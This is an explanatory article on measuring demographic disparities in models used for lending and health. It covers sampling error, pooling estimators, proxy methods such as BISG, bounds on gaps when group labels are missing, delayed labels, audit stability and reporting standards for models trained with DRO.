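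The government publishes individual mortgage records, without names, so anyone can compare how often lenders refuse applicants of different races. These records leave out credit scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a gap reflects discrimination. People also can't use them to calculate a model's error rates, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The public has no comparable data for credit cards or car loans.

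Discrimination law gives companies an indirect reason to measure disparities. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even unintentionally. A claimant usually starts by showing a statistical difference between groups. A company could cite worst-group training as evidence that it had looked for a less harmful model, but its good intentions wouldn't settle the case, because the claim is about outcomes.

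The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority wherever possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop the doctrine from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department's Office of Legal Counsel has since rejected the legal basis of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

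Workers can still sue despite these changes, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute by order. States can also enforce their own laws. But private claimants can't demand a company's records the way a federal investigator can, at least until a lawsuit is under way. Published results would help them decide whether they have a case, while results reported only to a federal agency are of little use to them if the agency takes no action.

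## How can disparities be measured when group data is scarce or missing?

Suppose a company wants to publish error rates by group but has test results for only 50 members of one group. If the model is wrong about ten of them, the measured error rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error (about twice the standard error) of 11 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

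The margin of error for the gap between two such groups of 50 people is about 16 points. Cutting the margin for one group to 2 points would take about 1,500 people from that group. Rates that apply to only part of a group are even harder to estimate. If ten of the 50 people would repay a loan, the true positive rate depends on those ten alone.

### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Just as it lowers the worst-group score, sampling error inflates the largest gap among many groups. Suppose that every group has a true error rate of 20% and 50 test cases. There is no disparity, but the gap between the best and worst measured rates grows with the number of groups:

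| Number of groups | Average measured gap (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 21 |

Chance variation in the samples tends to raise the highest measured rate and lower the lowest. A company that tests more combinations of race, sex and age will therefore tend to find a larger gap, even if its model works equally well for everyone.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising disparities across many groups, including the largest gap, and found that all six are biased upwards. They chose to correct the variance of the groups' rates, because the size of its bias is known:

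expected measured variance = true variance + mean of σₖ²

where σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate. The correction subtracts an estimate of the last term. In the example, σₖ² is 0.2 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.0032 for every group, so the measured variance averages 0.0032 and the corrected variance averages about zero.

The corrected figure still needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap, a common method, draws many new samples from the test data, with repeats, and recomputes the statistic for each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Here, the bootstrap includes the noise about twice, because each new sample varies around the measured rates, which already vary around the true ones. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both sources of noise. They tested this in simulations with about 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true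 variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0 | 0 | 99.3 |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

On the Adult income data, true positive rates differed significantly between racial groups and between age groups, but after the double correction the intervals for these differences included zero. This doesn't show that the model served the groups equally well. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about fifteen people, which is too few to learn much about how the model treats that group.

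The variance can also be small even when one group has a serious problem. If 39 groups have the same error rate and the fortieth's is 20 points higher, the standard deviation across groups is only about 3 points. This is another reason to publish each group's rate and not only a summary.

### Pooling information across groups

Another way to reduce noise is to let each group's estimate draw on the other groups' data. The simplest version moves every measured rate towards the overall rate:

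estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the typical difference between a group's true rate and the overall rate, and σ²/n is the sampling variance for a group of n people. Suppose the overall error rate is 20%, τ is 4 points and σ² is 0.16. A group of 50 with a measured rate of 30% gets an estimate of 23%. A group of 1,000 with the same measured rate gets 29%, because its own data are more reliable.

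*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) refines this pooling for combinations of attributes. It treats the error rate for older women, for instance, as the sum of a level shared by all groups, an effect of being a woman, an effect of being older and an effect specific to older women. The estimate for older women can then draw on data about other women and about older men. To decide how much to pool, *SureMap* uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error of the pooled results without setting any data aside.

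In tests on hospital records and the Adult dataset, SureMap's estimates were significantly more accurate than those of earlier methods, especially for small groups. On a speech recognition dataset, it did about as well as an older pooling method.

Companies that use the same model can also pool their results by sharing only group averages and counts. Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data and evaluated it in 50 other US states and territories, using a tenth of the data from each. Pooling typically halved the average error of the estimates compared with measuring each group separately, although it made the estimates less accurate in two of the 50 places.

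The drawback is that pooling makes groups look more alike. In the example, it shrinks the gap between the measured error rate for the group of 50 and the overall rate from 10 points to about 3. If the group's true rate is 30%, the pooled figure badly understates the harm. Khodak and colleagues warn that this could make a model look fairer than it is and recommend examining confidence intervals too. A company could also pick whichever method gave the smaller gap, so it should publish both the pooled and unpooled rates.

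### Collecting the missing labels

Correction and pooling both require knowing who belongs to which group. Without that information, the most direct solution is to test the model on a separate audit sample of volunteers. A random sample would need about 75,000 people to include 1,500 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, so it is cheaper to recruit from small groups deliberately. The recruits may differ from the people the model is used on, and a lender still won't know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

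A company can instead ask its existing customers or applicants. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), US lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer is used only to check compliance and won't affect the decision. But willingness to answer may be related to the outcome. Suppose a lender approves 700 and refuses 300 of the 1,000 applicants from one group. If 60% of the approved and 40% of the refused applicants state their group, the lender measures a refusal rate of 120/540, or 22%, instead of 30%. This could happen even if the lender asks before deciding, because people who expect a refusal may be less willing to answer.

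If people don't want the company to know their group, a trusted third party could hold the group labels. The company would send the third party the model's decisions and get back only counts for each group. But this creates another collection of sensitive records, and mistakes in matching decisions to labels would distort the counts.

Encrypted computation can be used to measure disparities without any single organisation holding the group labels. In one simple scheme, each person sends one number to each of two organisations. The two numbers add up to 1 for members of the group and to 0 for everyone else, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number, so neither number alone reveals whether the person is a member. The company tells both organisations whom it refused. Each organisation adds up its numbers for those people, and the sum of the two totals is the number of group members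 refused.

This method fails if the two organisations secretly combine their data or if people lie. A count that covers only one or two people can also reveal their group, though differential privacy reduces this risk by adding noise to the counts. In the simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues, noisy counts for 1,000 people rarely led to a wrong conclusion at ε = 0.5 or above. With more than 5,000 people, this was also true at ε = 0.05, which gives much stronger privacy protection.

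In 2018, Chen and colleagues wrote that auditors had to guess people's groups from proxies partly because secure protocols of this kind were lacking.

### How a proxy distorts a gap

The best-known proxy method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines a person's surname and address with census figures to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in an investigation of car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank.

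The method is much less accurate for the two smallest groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports AUCs of 0.61 and 0.77 for them, compared with more than 0.9 for every other group. Random guessing would give 0.5.

Even accurate probabilities of group membership can lead to a wrong estimate of the disparity. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a high-income neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns all residents to their neighbourhood's larger group would find rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

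They instead count each person partly in both groups, according to the probabilities. A resident of the high-income neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. This gives the right answer in the first example, but not in every case. The next table adds their second example and a third that reverses it.

| Lending policy | True gap | Most likely group | Weighted by probability |
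| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours have equal chances | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Disadvantaged applicants have a 10-point advantage over neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Advantaged applicants have a 10-point advantage over neighbours | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Weighting treats neighbours as equally likely to be approved whatever their group, so it hides part of the gap if the lender discriminates between neighbours, as in the last row. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the weighted estimate is correct if group and decision are unrelated among people with the same proxy values. This condition holds automatically if the proxy includes every input to the model, because people with the same proxy values then get the same decision. But the auditor would need group probabilities based on all those inputs, and census tables of surnames and addresses don't provide them.

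The researchers also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had reported their race. They used only the racial make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood as the proxy. Assigning applicants to groups exaggerated the approval gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Assigning only applicants whose probability of belonging to a group was above 90%, instead of above 50%, made the exaggeration worse and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

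### The range of gaps that the data allow

An auditor who has decisions in one dataset and group membership in another often can't find the true gap between groups, however large both datasets are. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proposes reporting every gap consistent with both datasets.

If a share p of a neighbourhood belongs to a group and the lender approves a share q of its residents, then the share who belong to the group and get approved must lie between

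max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

In the last row of the table, the lender approves 77 of the 100 people in the high-income neighbourhood, where 30 residents belong to the disadvantaged group. The lender must have approved between 7 and 30 of them. In the low-income neighbourhood, the lender approves 23 people and 70 residents belong to the group, so it approved between 0 and 23 of them. The group's overall approval rate is therefore between 7% and 53%, and the advantaged group's is between 47% and 93%. The gap could be anything from 86 points in favour of the advantaged group to 6 points against it. The weighted estimate of 22 points is only one value in this range.

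A proxy that better predicts either the group or the decision could narrow the range, but more data of the same kind would not. For example, if the lender approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the range shrinks to a single value, 40 points, even though addresses still don't reveal anyone's group.

Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges of possible disparities in mortgage lending when they used location and income as proxies for race. Assuming that approval changes smoothly with income narrowed the ranges only slightly. For doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, genetic data predicted race very well, and the ranges were narrow. A wide range can still be useful if it excludes zero, because a disparity must then exist. The limits of the range are estimated from samples, so they need their own confidence intervals.

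If the full range is too wide to be useful, an auditor can publish how the estimate changes under different assumptions about the proxy's accuracy. *De-Biasing the Bias* provides formulas for this but acknowledges that they may be of limited use for the groups whose probabilities are least accurate.

### Labels that arrive late

A label can also be missing on the day of the audit and appear later. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 5.3 million adult patients from more than 1,000 US primary care practices. Every patient's race or ethnicity was eventually recorded, but for over 73% it reached the researchers' database late. For more than half, the delay was at least 60 days.

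The researchers reconstructed how an assessment of health disparities in the first quarter of 2018 would have looked at the end of that quarter. Only 59% of the patients had a recorded race by then. Those with delayed records were older and less healthy on average, so the early data made most conditions and procedures look rarer than they were. Across all groups and outcomes, the rates were off by an average of 2.15 points.

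Errors in the same direction partly cancel when we subtract one group's rate from another's. For a common diabetes blood test, the average error was 4.8 points for a group's rate but 1.3 for a gap between groups. Local figures could be much further off. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no gap in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than 5 points. For single practices, 13% of the rates were wrong by more than 10 points, and many of these rates probably involved groups with few patients.

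Guessing the missing labels from names and addresses made the estimated rates more accurate for all six health outcomes, but significantly improved the estimates of the gaps between groups for only three. Gosciak and colleagues recommend reducing the delays and reassessing past disparities as labels arrive. They also point out that an organisation could exploit delays to get a more favourable audit. Publishing the date of the data and the share of missing labels would make this harder.

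The study measured disparities in health and care rather than in a model's errors, and it excluded patients whose race was never recorded. It therefore doesn't show how much late labels would distort an audit of a model.

### Does missing group data change an audit's recommendation?

An audit often compares several ways of reducing bias and recommends one. In a 2025 study, revised in 2026, Tomar tested whether this recommendation depends on having complete group labels. The audits covered four prediction tasks based on US census data, with 28 ways of dividing each into training and test data. Each audit was run with five random seeds, which determine its random choices, for a total of 560 combinations.

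In each audit, Tomar compared an ordinary model with four alternatives, including Hardt and colleagues' separate cut-offs for equalised odds, and picked one by a fixed rule, such as the highest worst-group accuracy. Tomar then hid between 20% and 100% of the group labels and repeated the comparison. Some versions hid a larger share of the labels for people outside the largest combination of race and sex.

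Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new seed changed it in 53.8%. The rerun figure was 66.1% when the method was chosen for the highest worst-group accuracy, so a single audit is weak evidence about which method is best for the worst-off group.

Missing labels may still do harm. Tomar hid them only from the methods for reducing bias and kept every label for evaluating the models and choosing between them. An organisation without labels couldn't have measured the disparities. The comparison is also uneven, because the reruns used different samples of the data, while the audits with hidden labels used the same sample as the complete audits.

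With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons. This figure overstates the real changes because two of the alternatives then made the same predictions as the ordinary model, and the audit broke ties alphabetically, so it could recommend the same model under a different name. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

The cut-offs for equalised odds narrowed the gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points on average, but they also lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-off combination. Part of this loss is due to the choice of measure, because the method aims for balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-off combination. Tomar found no sign that the harm fell mainly on one combination and describes the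 result as levelling down.

Another result shows why an audit needs a baseline. In 94.2% of the cases where these cut-offs narrowed a gap by race or by sex, results for groups defined by both race and sex got worse on at least one measure. The same pattern appeared in 55% of comparisons between two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. Among the very few models with adjusted cut-offs that kept overall accuracy within a point of the ordinary model's, the figure was 61.7%, which is not clearly above the 55% baseline.

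Tomar proposes nine things that every such audit should disclose:

| Question | What the audit should state |
| --- | --- |
| What did it compare? | All candidate methods; the rule for choosing between them; any candidates with identical predictions |
| Is the effect larger than noise? | How often results change in a rerun with complete labels; how many labels were available; whether some groups lost more labels than others |
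| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations of attributes; worst-group accuracy next to overall accuracy; which group is worst off and how often that changes |

An organisation could meet this standard with one extra run and no new group data. Tomar has not yet tested whether the standard helps regulators or other readers. The nine items don't include a confidence interval for each group's results, which readers would also need. Small groups need particular attention because the study's minimum of 25 test cases excluded, on average, about six of the eighteen possible combinations of race and sex.

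### Disparities in a changed population

A precise measurement can still go out of date when the model meets different people. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, apply the idea behind DRO to this problem. Instead of training a model on the worst case, they keep the model fixed and look for the largest disparity in a set of possible populations:

max { |disparity under Q| : Q within a Wasserstein distance δ of the data }

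The strictest version of the distance lets each person's features change by at most δ. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a credit score above a cut-off, and each of two groups has 100 applicants. The lender approves 60 from group A and 50 from group B, a gap of 10 points. If five people in group A are just below the cut-off and eight in group B are just above it, small changes in their scores could shift the approvals to 65 and 42, a gap of 23 points. The gap is more stable when few people are near the cut-off. Other versions limit the average change instead, so a few people's features can change a lot if most people's stay the same.

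The same calculation can allow for sampling error. If the auditor chooses δ to suit the sample size, the worst-case disparity around the sample is, with high probability, at least as large as the true disparity in the population.

The method depends on complete and accurate records, because it doesn't allow anyone's group or true outcome to change. The share of each group with each outcome therefore stays fixed. This matters more for demographic parity than for equalised odds, because if fewer people in one group were qualified next year, the gap in selection rates could change in a way the bound doesn't cover. The auditor also has to decide how large a change to allow for, and one sample can't show how much the population will change.

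### What to report about a model trained with DRO

A report on a model trained with DRO should let readers check whether the training helped the worst-off group and how certain the evidence is. It should include:

- The training objective and its settings. For group DRO, these include the definitions of the groups, and for CVaR, the value of α.
- Each group's size, mean loss, error rates and selection rate on new test data. The loss shows what training tried to reduce, and the rates show how the model's decisions affect people.
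- The same results for an average-loss model tuned with equal care. Otherwise readers can't tell whether DRO made any difference.
- The gaps between groups, including combinations of attributes, with the formula for each summary and any correction or pooling.
- A confidence interval for every rate and gap, and the spread of results across several training runs.
- The number of people with no group label, the date of the data, and the groups that were too small to include. If the labels come from proxies, the report should give the full range of possible gaps.
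- The use of group labels at every stage, including tuning and early stopping. The published results should come from people whose data played no part in tuning, because the version with the highest score probably owes some of its lead to luck.
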